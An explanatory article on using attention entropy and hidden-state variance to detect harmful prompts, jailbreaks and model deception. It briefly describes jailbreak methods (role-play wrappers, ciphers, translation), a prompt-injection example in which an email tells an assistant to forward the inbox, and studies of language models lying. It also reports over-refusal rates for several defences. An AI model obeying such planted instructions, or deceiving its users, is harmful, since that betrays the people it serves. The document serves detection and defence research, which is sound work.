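# Attention entropy and hidden-state variance as signals of harmful intent in language models

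## What are attention entropy and hidden-state variance, and why might they reveal harmful intent?

Attention entropy and hidden-state variance are statistics that summarise activity inside a language model as it processes text. Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head, one of the model's components, spreads its weight over the words so far. Hidden-state variance measures how far the model's internal numbers lie from their average. Both take little computation for anyone who can inspect the model while it runs. Researchers have proposed these or closely related statistics as warning signs that a user is asking for something dangerous or that the model is giving an answer it internally represents as false.

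Internal signals are appealing because the model's processing of harmful requests might have something in common however the requests are disguised. A filter that checks only the text has to handle every disguise, and people keep inventing new ones.

### From text to numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces about 2.6 million numbers (20 × 32 × 4,096), which a detector has to reduce to one score.

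*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which starts as the token's initial vector. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the content of its stream at that point, which equals the initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix and converts the result into the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

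A typical layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The other is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For a token at position i, a head computes a "query" vector qᵢ, and for each token it can look at, a "key" vector kⱼ. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

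(In practice models also divide the products by a constant first.) The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of information from the tokens it looks at, and adds the result to the stream of token i. In the models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore draw on the whole prompt, which makes the last position a natural place to take measurements.

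### Attention entropy

Weights that add up to 1 have the form of a probability distribution, so Claude Shannon's 1948 formula for entropy applies to them. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) credits Ghader and Monz (2017) with this way of treating attention. For a head with weights p₁ to pₙ over n tokens, the attention entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

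H is zero when one token takes all the weight. It reaches its maximum, log n, when every token gets the same share.

An attention head that assigns weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four tokens has an entropy of 0.94, using natural logarithms. The large weight contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, and each small one contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. A head with four equal weights of 0.25 has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39.

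The maximum grows with the number of tokens, which makes raw values hard to compare. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, gives a concrete case: one of its datasets offers 4 items to attend to and the other 35, and the highest possible entropy differs between them by a factor of about 2.6. The usual remedy is to divide by the maximum:

H_norm = H / log n

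Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1. The head with one dominant weight scores 0.94 / 1.39 = 0.68, and the head with equal weights scores 1. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against attempts to bypass models' safety training, uses this form. Dividing by log n keeps the maximum at 1 for texts of any length, but longer texts also change attention in other ways.

The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 62 layers of 32 heads, according to Kumar (2026) in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which makes 1,984 entropies for every token. Most studies average across heads, and the result depends on whether they average the entropies or average the attention weights first and then compute the entropy. Suppose one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B. Each has an entropy of zero, so the average entropy is zero.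 If a researcher averages the weights first, A and B get 0.5 each, and the normalised entropy over the two tokens is 1, the highest possible value. The TabPFN study states the general rule for averaging over inputs. Because entropy is a concave function, averaging the weights first can only raise the result or leave it unchanged. Dang and colleagues compute entropy for each head and then average, while *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to study how models learn to reason, averages over heads first. Two papers can therefore report different values of "attention entropy" for the same model and the same text.

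Entropy also does not depend on which token receives the weight. A head that puts 0.7 on "explosive" and a head that puts 0.7 on "the" have the same entropy if their other weights match.

### Hidden-state variance

"Hidden-state variance" can refer to at least four quantities, depending on what varies and what stays fixed. In each formula below, m is the average of whatever the sum runs over, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a vector v.

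| Variance across | What stays fixed | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the d entries of one vector | prompt, layer, token | (1/d) Σₖ (hₖ − m)² |
| the n token positions of a prompt | prompt, layer | (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − m‖² |
| the L layers | prompt, token | (1/L) Σₗ ‖hₗ − m‖² |
| N prompts | layer, position (often the last token) | (1/N) Σₓ ‖hₓ − m‖² |

Either the variance across entries or the variance across positions can be zero when the other is not. For example, if a prompt has two tokens with hidden states (2, 2) and (6, 6), the variance across entries is zero for both tokens, since the entries of each vector are equal, but the variance across positions is 8. If both tokens have the hidden state (1, 3) instead, the variance across entries is 1 and the variance across positions is zero.

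Another weakness of the variance across entries is that it can change when the model's behaviour does not. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so one could rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. For example, rotating (2, 2) by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 0), which raises the variance across entries from 0 to 2. The variances across positions, layers and prompts would not change, because they depend only on distances between vectors, which a rotation preserves.

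Variance across prompts, unlike the others, is a property of a set of prompts, so it can't be calculated for a single request. A detector based on this idea would have to measure something else, such as the new request's distance from the average of a reference set, and its result would depend on which prompts were in that set.

Some studies measure spread indirectly. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) measured how similar the vectors of different tokens in the same input are, which is related to variance across positions. Dang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of whole prompts in three dimensions, so readers can judge the spread across prompts by eye.

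### Prediction entropy

Prediction entropy uses the same formula on a different distribution, namely the model's probabilities for the next token:

H_pred = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where v runs over the entire vocabulary. Low prediction entropy means that the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation. Nothing ties it to attention entropy. After "The capital of France is", a head can distribute its weight evenly over all five words while the model is close to certain of "Paris". After "My favourite colour is", a head can put everything on "colour" and the next word remains wide open.

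Researchers can also compute prediction entropy at middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a layer's hidden state. This gives one value per layer, which they can follow through the model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the pattern of these values encodes harmful intent. Papers often call both prediction entropy and attention entropy just "entropy", so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

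### Harmful content, harmful intent, jailbreaks and deception

Harmful content is text that asks for or contains something dangerous, whatever its author wants. Harmful intent means that the person asking aims to cause harm. A nurse writing a warning leaflet might ask what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, which is harmful content even though she means no harm. A burglar who asks how long families in his town usually go away in August has harmful intent, although nothing in the text is alarming.

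A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. For example, someone who was refused a poison recipe might ask for a scene in a play in which an old chemist recites the recipe to her apprentice. Besides such role-play, Dang and colleagues list translating the request into other languages, encoding it in a cipher, searching automatically for prompts that work, and escalating over many turns of conversation. A jailbreak does not imply harmful intent, since safety researchers write them to test their own models.

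Deception concerns the model's conduct, not the user's. For example, a model deceives if it says that the capital of Australia is Sydney in order to mislead, although it represents Canberra as the right answer. That representation separates deception from an ordinary mistake, so researchers need a way to check for it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines a lie by an AI as a statement that the AI believes is false. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, compared true and false completions from the same models. Their online summary of the study counts a wrong output as a lie if and only if the model can produce the correct answer when instructed to tell the truth. Kumar draws some of his examples from a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts an estimate of its belief. None of these tests checks whether the model aims to mislead.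 Under Dombrowski and Corlouer's rule, a model that names the wrong capital because the user told it to would count as lying, even if nobody is fooled.

A language model receives only tokens, so if a novelist and a poisoner type the same sentence into the same model after the same instructions, the attention weights and hidden states will be identical. No statistic computed from them can distinguish the two people. An internal signal can track a user's intent only as far as the text reveals it. When a model is deceptive, the contradiction researchers want to find is between its output and its internal state, so there is at least something internal to look for. Success at detecting a model's deception is therefore not much evidence that the same methods can detect a user's intent, or the reverse.

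### Probes and AUROC

Entropy and variance are fixed formulas. The main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. Kumar's probes are logistic regressions, the most common type. Such a probe gives each entry of the hidden state h a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

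If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 weights w and one offset b, which it learns from examples labelled, say, "honest" and "deceptive". That flexibility makes probes much stronger than a single entropy value, but it also lets them learn anything that happens to separate the two sets of examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as a correlational method, meaning that a successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with the label, but not that the model uses it.

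Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a detector uses normalised attention entropy as its score and gives six invented prompts the following scores.

| Rank | Score | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | harmful |
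| 2 | 0.74 | harmful |
| 3 | 0.70 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.62 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.58 | harmless |
| 6 | 0.55 | harmless |

Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.62 and the harmless prompt scores 0.70, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. If the detector had instead treated low entropy as the sign of harm, the same data would give 1/9, or 0.11. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore indicates a real difference in the opposite direction from the one expected, and such a detector is usable only if that direction stays the same on new data.

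### Why there might be a signal

Researchers give three main reasons for expecting these statistics to respond to harm or deception. All of them are hypotheses.

The alarming-words hypothesis is that attention concentrates on dangerous words. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed it to explain why models refuse harmless questions. The paper argues that models take shortcuts that lead to "over-attention" to words such as "kill", so they can refuse a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. If attention heads do concentrate on such words, their entropy should fall when one appears. But the hypothesis comes from harmless prompts, and a detector built on it would presumably flag the question about the stalled program too. A word can also cause a refusal without receiving extra attention. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) considers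 the possibility that late-layer MLPs alter the hidden state after the model has read the word, a change that attention entropy would miss.

According to the distraction hypothesis, a disguise or a planted instruction draws the model's attention away from the text it should focus on. The idea comes from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. *Attention Tracker* (2024) proposes to detect this with a "focus score", which is the attention on the original instruction, averaged over a preselected set of heads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. *DETAM* (2025) applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks and compares the attention on the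 real request with the attention on the text wrapped around it.

A focus score differs from attention entropy because it can change while the entropy stays the same. For example, a head's weights on four tokens might shift from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7. If the first token is the instruction, its weight falls from 0.7 to 0.1, but the entropy is 0.94 before and after. Distraction raises attention entropy only if the weight spreads over many tokens instead of settling on a new one.

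The cognitive-load hypothesis about deception comes from research on people. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou et al., 2013) reviews a family of theories in which lying is mentally demanding. In one of them, a question automatically brings the truth to mind, and the liar then decides to lie, holds back the truth, and constructs a plausible alternative. Other theories add the effort of watching the listener for suspicion. This effort should lengthen response times and widen the pupils, at least for lies the speaker has not rehearsed.

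Psychologists disagree about whether lying takes more effort than telling the truth. *When deception becomes easy* describes newer theories in which the effort of lying varies with the circumstances and lying is not always harder. Neequaye (2023), in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, reviewed seven justifications for the idea that lying is harder and judged their theoretical fitness to be variable and unknown.

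The findings about people do not automatically apply to language models. Dombrowski and Corlouer, who took the human research as their inspiration, acknowledge that a model performs the same number of operations every time it predicts a token. Hesitation, the most familiar sign of cognitive load in people, therefore has no counterpart within a single prediction. "Extra computation" has to mean something else, such as the model settling on its answer in later layers, and they looked for it by measuring prediction entropy at each layer. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), which is about difficult tasks rather than lying, uses attention entropy as a proxy for cognitive load, on the reasoning that a harder task requires the model to take more pieces of information into account at once. Kumar raises the concern that a probe that seems to detect deception might be responding to prediction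 entropy that merely accompanies it.

These hypotheses imply different signals for a detector to look for. Alarming words should lower attention entropy. Distraction may raise it or leave it unchanged, and load should raise it if the stand-in is a good one. A jailbreak that contains alarming words inside a long disguise could have opposing effects on entropy. Dang and colleagues, who build their defence on attention entropy, similarly argue that its absolute level is unreliable, because harmless prompts can spread attention widely while a malicious request in a short template or a code can concentrate it.

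The predictions for hidden-state variance are even weaker. If every token in a prompt attends to the same alarming word, so that a head adds the same vector to each position, the average hidden state shifts but the variance across positions is unchanged. If every token instead spreads its attention evenly over much the same text, the head again adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and the variance barely changes. Very low and very high attention entropy can therefore both have almost no direct effect on variance across positions.

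## What changes these numbers besides intent?

Attention entropy and hidden-state variance also depend on a prompt's length, punctuation and wording, and on the design of the model. Researchers who find that either measure differs between harmful and harmless prompts have to rule out these causes before attributing the difference to intent.

### Prompt length

The maximum attention entropy over n tokens is log n, so it rises with prompt length. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, the maximum is 3.00 for 20 tokens and 5.30 for 200. If a jailbreak wraps a 20-token request in 180 tokens of story, the entropy of a head that spreads its weight evenly rises by 2.30 nats, whatever the story is about.

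Dividing by log n removes this effect for a head that attends evenly to every token, but other heads stay sensitive to length. The table compares three invented heads at the last token of a short and a long prompt. In the third row, one token's query-key product is 5 higher than the others, which are all equal.

| Head | Entropy, 20 tokens | Entropy, 200 tokens | Normalised, 20 tokens | Normalised, 200 tokens |
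| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even weight on every token | 3.00 | 5.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even weight on five tokens, none elsewhere | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Fixed advantage for one token | 0.69 | 3.71 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The head that reads five tokens behaves the same way in both prompts and has the same raw entropy, but normalising makes it look more concentrated in the long prompt. The head with a fixed advantage for one token becomes less concentrated in the long prompt, because the many small weights on the other tokens add up. Its normalised entropy would be 0.96 at 2,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that normalised entropy approaches 1 as the text gets longer if the query-key products stay within fixed bounds.

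We don't know which pattern dominates in real models. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* that longer inputs make attention more peaked, which they measure by the share of weights below a small threshold. But the average weight across n tokens is 1/n, so that share can rise with length even if attention stays perfectly even. The safest remedy is to compare prompts of equal length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* avoids the problem by ranking tokens only against others in the same response, but a detector that has to compare whole prompts can't do that.

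### Attention sinks

In many language models, a large share of the attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often just a marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Xiao and colleagues and reports the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 in three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

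If a head gives the sink a weight of s and spreads the rest evenly over the other n − 1 tokens, its entropy is

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log((1 − s) / (n − 1))

Suppose a head gives one of 101 tokens a sink weight of 0.8 and spreads the rest of its attention evenly over the other 100. Its entropy is 1.42 nats. Lowering the sink weight to 0.7 raises the entropy by 40%, to 1.99 nats, even though attention to the other 100 tokens is still evenly spread. If the sink weight stays at 0.8 and the head spreads the rest of its attention over 10 tokens instead of 100, the entropy falls by only 0.46 nats, to 0.96. A tenfold change in the number of other tokens the head attends to therefore affects entropy less than a shift of 0.1 in the sink weight.

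One could drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Both sink weights would then give an entropy of log 100, or 4.61 nats. But this discards the sink weight, which may itself be informative. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much the model mixes information between tokens, which keeps the tokens' hidden states distinguishable. The first token contributes only a small vector, so a head that attends to it does almost nothing. They describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the sink. Its entropy is low in both cases, so entropy barely shows whether the head is active. The sink weight would show this, but for this head it would indicate only whether the previous token is an apostrophe.

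Attention sinks can form even when the text is meaningless. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, the share was 99% for natural text and 91% for random tokens. It was zero for a single repeated token, because every copy then has the same hidden state and none stands out as a sink. The share also tended to fall as inputs got longer, which is another way length affects entropy.

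The same study has some evidence against a topic effect. Gu and colleagues compared text from 17 domains and found that the domain had a negligible influence on their count of heads with a sink weight above 0.3. But the count would miss a fall in a head's sink weight from 0.8 to 0.7, the kind of shift that changes entropy by 40%, because both values are above the threshold.

How the text is prepared also affects these numbers. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always began with an opening marker. When they left the marker out at test time, the share of attention heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the model's predictions became much worse. Two teams that differ only in whether they include this marker could therefore report very different entropies for the same model and prompts.

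Averaging entropy over all attention heads can hide changes in the sensitive ones. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy for individual heads and found that some stay below a tiny value, such as 0.00001, for every token, while others vary from one token to the next. If nine of ten heads never change, the average changes only a tenth as much as the remaining head.

### Massive activations

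A few entries of a hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these outliers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found them in many models. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the four largest entries had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. The outliers in this model always appeared in the same two of the hidden state's 4,096 entries, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

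Variance squares each entry's distance from the mean, so these very large entries dominate a vector's variance. In a vector of 4,096 entries with a mean of zero and a variance of about 1, changing one entry to 1,000 adds 1,000² / 4,096, or about 244, to the variance. In the LLaMA2-7B example, even the smaller pair, 802 and 477, adds about 213 at its token. If researchers measure this variance at the last token of a one-sentence prompt, an instruction that ends in a full stop can score hundreds of times higher than a question that ends in a question mark. Chat formatting that adds tokens after the prompt would avoid this problem.

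The variance across token positions also depends on prompt length. Suppose one entry in the hidden state is 1,000 for the first token and zero for every other token, and the hidden states are otherwise identical. For a prompt of n tokens, the variance across positions is then 1,000² × (n − 1) / n², which is 47,500 for 20 tokens and 4,975 for 200. The variance falls by about nine tenths even though the tokens in the longer prompt are no more alike.

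*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why position matters so much. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes its hidden state towards a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies strongly, producing massive activations. The hidden states of full stops and line breaks move in the same direction, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many early heads. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The massive activations persist through the middle layers until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. They also help to create attention sinks, because they make the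 keys of the affected tokens nearly constant and easy for many heads to match.

Massive activations have nearly constant values and carry little information about the prompt. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, accuracy did not change. The model needs these values to be large, but they apparently don't need to vary with the text.

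A single massive activation could supply most of the hidden-state variance across prompts, but only at the tokens where massive activations occur. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, according to the text of the 2024 paper, while the ordinary entries the paper sampled had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. The largest activation's variance is therefore about 19,900, whereas 4,000 entries with a standard deviation of 0.6 contribute 1,440 in total. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that massive activations contribute little variance between inputs because they stay roughly constant, but they are constant only relative to their size.

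Massive activations also depend on how developers build and train a model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different normalisation layers. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks only from 46% to 45%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that another team avoided the usual outliers in a smaller model by changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Outliers remain a concern in newer designs, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies them in models that replace part of the usual attention mechanism. A variance threshold tuned on one model is therefore unlikely to work unchanged on another.

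### Normalisation and depth

Most current models rescale each hidden state before a layer reads it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Models also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which the formula leaves out. If every entry of a hidden state becomes ten times larger, the raw variance across entries becomes a hundred times larger, but the next layer receives the same numbers. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that attention in such models therefore depends mainly on the direction of a hidden state, not its length. Length still has an indirect effect, because each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes a long vector less than a short one.

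Measuring the variance across entries after normalisation doesn't make it more informative. RMSNorm makes the average squared entry exactly 1, so the variance is 1 minus the square of the mean entry. If the entries average out near zero, every prompt gets a value close to 1. The raw variance is ‖h‖² / d minus the square of the mean, so it mostly measures the hidden state's length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* examined seven models and found that these lengths fall in a narrow range, so hidden states differ mainly in direction. The variance across entries discards almost all information about direction, which a probe can use.

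Raw variance also grows with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this, in which each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, so the expected squared length of the sum is L. Under the same assumptions, the variance across layers is (L² − 1) / (6L), which is about 5.3 for 32 layers and 10.7 for 64. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the variance even when the prompt stays the same.

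Real layers are not independent, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the residual stream's length grows faster when a layer's output points partly in the stream's existing direction. In its experiments, the stream in standard models was up to 120 times as long as in a design that prevents this growth, or up to 14,400 times in squared length. Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12 to 32 layers and found that the variance across entries at the last layer increased substantially with depth.

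Depth is easier to control for than punctuation or length, because harmful and harmless prompts measured at the same layer of the same model have passed through the same number of additions. The growth in variance with depth becomes misleading when researchers compare different layers or models, or when they average raw variance over all layers, since the deepest layers can then determine most of the average.

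Length also affects variance. Muhtar and colleagues show that if a head attends evenly to n tokens whose contributions are independent, the variance of its output is proportional to 1/n, as for any average of independent quantities. A head that puts 80% of its weight on a sink attends far less evenly, so the real effect is probably smaller.

### Ordinary wording

Prompts of equal length can differ in attention entropy within the same model for harmless linguistic reasons. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied "coherence illusions", in which an incoherent story seems coherent because it mentions a matching word in the wrong place. In one story, translated from Dutch, Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" ate an apple. This is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before, but the earlier mention of an apple makes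 the mistake easier to miss. The comparison story replaces the green apple with a green pear, so it mentions no apple before "again".

Researchers compared the attention entropy of each head at the word "again" in two incoherent versions of a story that differ by one noun. In a medium-sized Dutch version of GPT-2, some heads had higher entropy in the version with the misleading apple and others had lower, mostly in the later half of the layers. In EuroLLM, a larger multilingual model, the differences were strongest in the middle layers.

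These differences seem to be more than noise. Takmaz and colleagues zeroed out the information passed on by the 25 heads with the largest differences. The model's predictions stayed about the same for the story without an earlier apple but changed for the versions that had one, which suggests the heads help track earlier mentions. However, the entropy results are shown as heat maps without effect sizes or significance tests, and the main experiment has only 36 sets of stories. Because entropy rose in some heads and fell in others, an average over all heads might hardly change. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary wording can affect individual heads, but only weak evidence about the averages that many detectors would use.

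The misleading apple also made the next word easier to predict, but attention entropy and prediction entropy are only loosely related in general. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found a correlation of −0.19 between them across 97,995 tokens of generated reasoning, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. Controlling for prediction entropy would thus leave most of the variation in attention entropy unexplained. Trained probes, like fixed statistics, are also sensitive to wording.

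### The limit set by the text

Even if researchers controlled for all of this, internal signals still could not distinguish between users with different intents if the model had received exactly the same text, including instructions and earlier messages. As mentioned earlier, the same text produces the same activations, whoever is asking. Rounding differences between computers can change the activations slightly, but these changes have nothing to do with intent.

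Information theory states the limit more generally. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the activations A are a function of the context C, then for a user's intent U the data-processing inequality gives

I(U; A) ≤ I(U; C)

Activations cannot contain more information about intent than the context does, because anyone with the context and a copy of the model could calculate the activations.

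Suppose 100 people with harmful intent and 100 without it ask about the same drug, and everyone uses one of two wordings. Sixty of the harmful group and 20 of the harmless group choose wording A, and the rest choose wording B. The best possible detector ranks A above B but cannot separate people who used the same wording. A randomly chosen harmful user then ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.70, and no measurement inside the model can exceed that. More context could raise this limit, for example if earlier messages mention a quarrel with a neighbour.

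The inequality concerns how much information exists, not how hard it is to extract. A request in a cipher contains the same information as the plain request, but a keyword filter won't detect it. If the model deciphers the text in its early layers, a simple probe on a later layer might. In a harmless example, Takmaz and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which of four versions of a story GPT-2 had read, including the two about the misleading apple. The probe reached 72% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, though this is probably somewhat optimistic because it was the best of 40 training rounds as judged on the test data. Two of the four versions contain the same words in a different order, so a classifier that only counts words could not distinguish them. GPT-2 had already combined the words in a way that a simple classifier could use.

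This reply is correct and is the best reason to look inside a model, but it supports probes more than it supports entropy or variance. Attention entropy is computed from the attention weights, so the same inequality applies, and reducing thousands of weights to one number can lose information about intent but can't add any. The number will be useful only if the model's processing happens to make the relevant clue change the spread.

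The limit matters much less for deception by the model, because whether the model contradicts what it represents as true depends on its own computation. If a given model always chooses its most probable next token, the context determines both its answer and the internal representation behind it. The context therefore determines whether the model is deceptive in this sense, so the inequality still holds, but the limit is as high as it can be. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, the sampled tokens become part of the context, and the same reasoning applies to the finished answer.

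Activations can also reveal differences that the text doesn't show. Two models might both answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, one while representing Canberra as the right answer and the other because it learned the wrong fact. The transcripts are identical, but the hidden states can differ because the models' weights differ. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but researchers still have to find a measurement that separates the lie from the mistake, and neither attention entropy nor hidden-state variance is guaranteed to do so.

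## Does attention entropy separate harmful prompts from harmless ones?

In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed attention dispersion entropy, which averages attention entropy over a model's heads, layers and generation steps. They compared five kinds of jailbreak on two Llama 2 models and found that the more successful kinds generally drew less attention to sensitive words. They therefore treated widely spread attention as a warning sign and designed a defence that combines it with the uncertainty of the model's output.

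A shift of attention away from sensitive words is weak evidence of a change in entropy, because the attention may move to another word instead of spreading out. Length may also explain part of the finding, since each word tends to receive a smaller share of attention in a longer prompt. The formula includes an adjustment for the number of tokens, n, but Pu and colleagues do not specify how it works, so length remains a possible explanation. If they divide by n instead of log n, the score for perfectly even attention falls from 0.15 at 20 tokens to 0.03 at 200.

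There is much more evidence on TERM, the defence that Dang and colleagues built on attention entropy. Their experiments suggest that attention entropy can distinguish many jailbreaks from ordinary questions, but that the result depends heavily on the harmless prompts chosen for comparison. TERM also blocks most attacks in its main tests, but this is poor evidence that entropy detects harm.

### How TERM works

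TERM monitors one layer while the model writes its answer. When attention in that layer becomes more spread out than it was in the prompt, TERM changes what the layer adds to the residual stream. It repeats five steps for every new token:

1. It calculates the normalised attention entropy of each head, counting only attention to recent tokens, and averages the values over all heads in the layer and the last few positions. This gives the current entropy, Hₜ.
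2. It subtracts a baseline, which is the same average over the last tokens of the prompt, and a small margin δ. The deviation is dₜ = Hₜ − H_base − δ.
3. It divides the deviation by its recent typical size, √vₜ, where vₜ = (1 − α)vₜ₋₁ + αdₜ². A sigmoid then converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1: ηₜ = σ(κ(dₜ/√vₜ − τ)).
4. It combines the new activation with earlier ones: Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ.
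5. It multiplies the layer's update at the most recent positions by ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

A multiplier of 1 leaves the update unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 makes the layer subtract what it would have added. TERM needs no training and no predefined "refusal direction", which many competing defences add to the hidden states.

With the reference settings for Llama-3.1-8B (α = 0.08, κ = 20, τ = 0.3, ρ = 0.5, β = 9), TERM behaves almost like a switch. Suppose the first deviation is a rise of 0.02. The typical deviation at that point is √0.08 × 0.02, so the scaled deviation is 1/√0.08, or 3.54, and the activation is practically 1. C₁ is then 0.5, and the multiplier is 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5, which TERM limits to −1. A rise of 0.2 would have the same effect, while a fall of either size would leave the update almost untouched. This assumes the deviation is above a small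 floor that prevents division by zero. Even if the next activation is zero, C₂ is 0.25, which is enough to fully reverse the update for a second token.

### How well the defence performs

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven families of jailbreak, including role-play, ciphers and translation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response blocked the harmful aim. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that don't get a substantive answer, on XSTest and OKTest. Both consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

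| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, TERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.14% | 97.00% | 5.60% | 1.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43% | 98.43% | 5.00% | 0.60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.29% | 89.29% | 13.73% | 6.77% |

TERM did better on both measures than all seven defences in the main comparison. The closest competitor on Llama, AdaSteer, blocked 91.86% of attacks with 2.13% over-refusal. TERM also ran at 94.3% of the undefended model's speed, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.73 percentage points for Llama and 3.79 for Qwen2.5.

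The gains were less consistent on nine other models, where the average share of blocked attacks rose by 0.57 to 42.43 percentage points. On Qwen3-14B it rose from 72.71% to 79.14%, but over-refusal also rose, from 2.87% to 7.40%. On this model, TERM blocked 15.85% of all attack prompts that had succeeded without it, but let through another 8.62% that the model had blocked without it.

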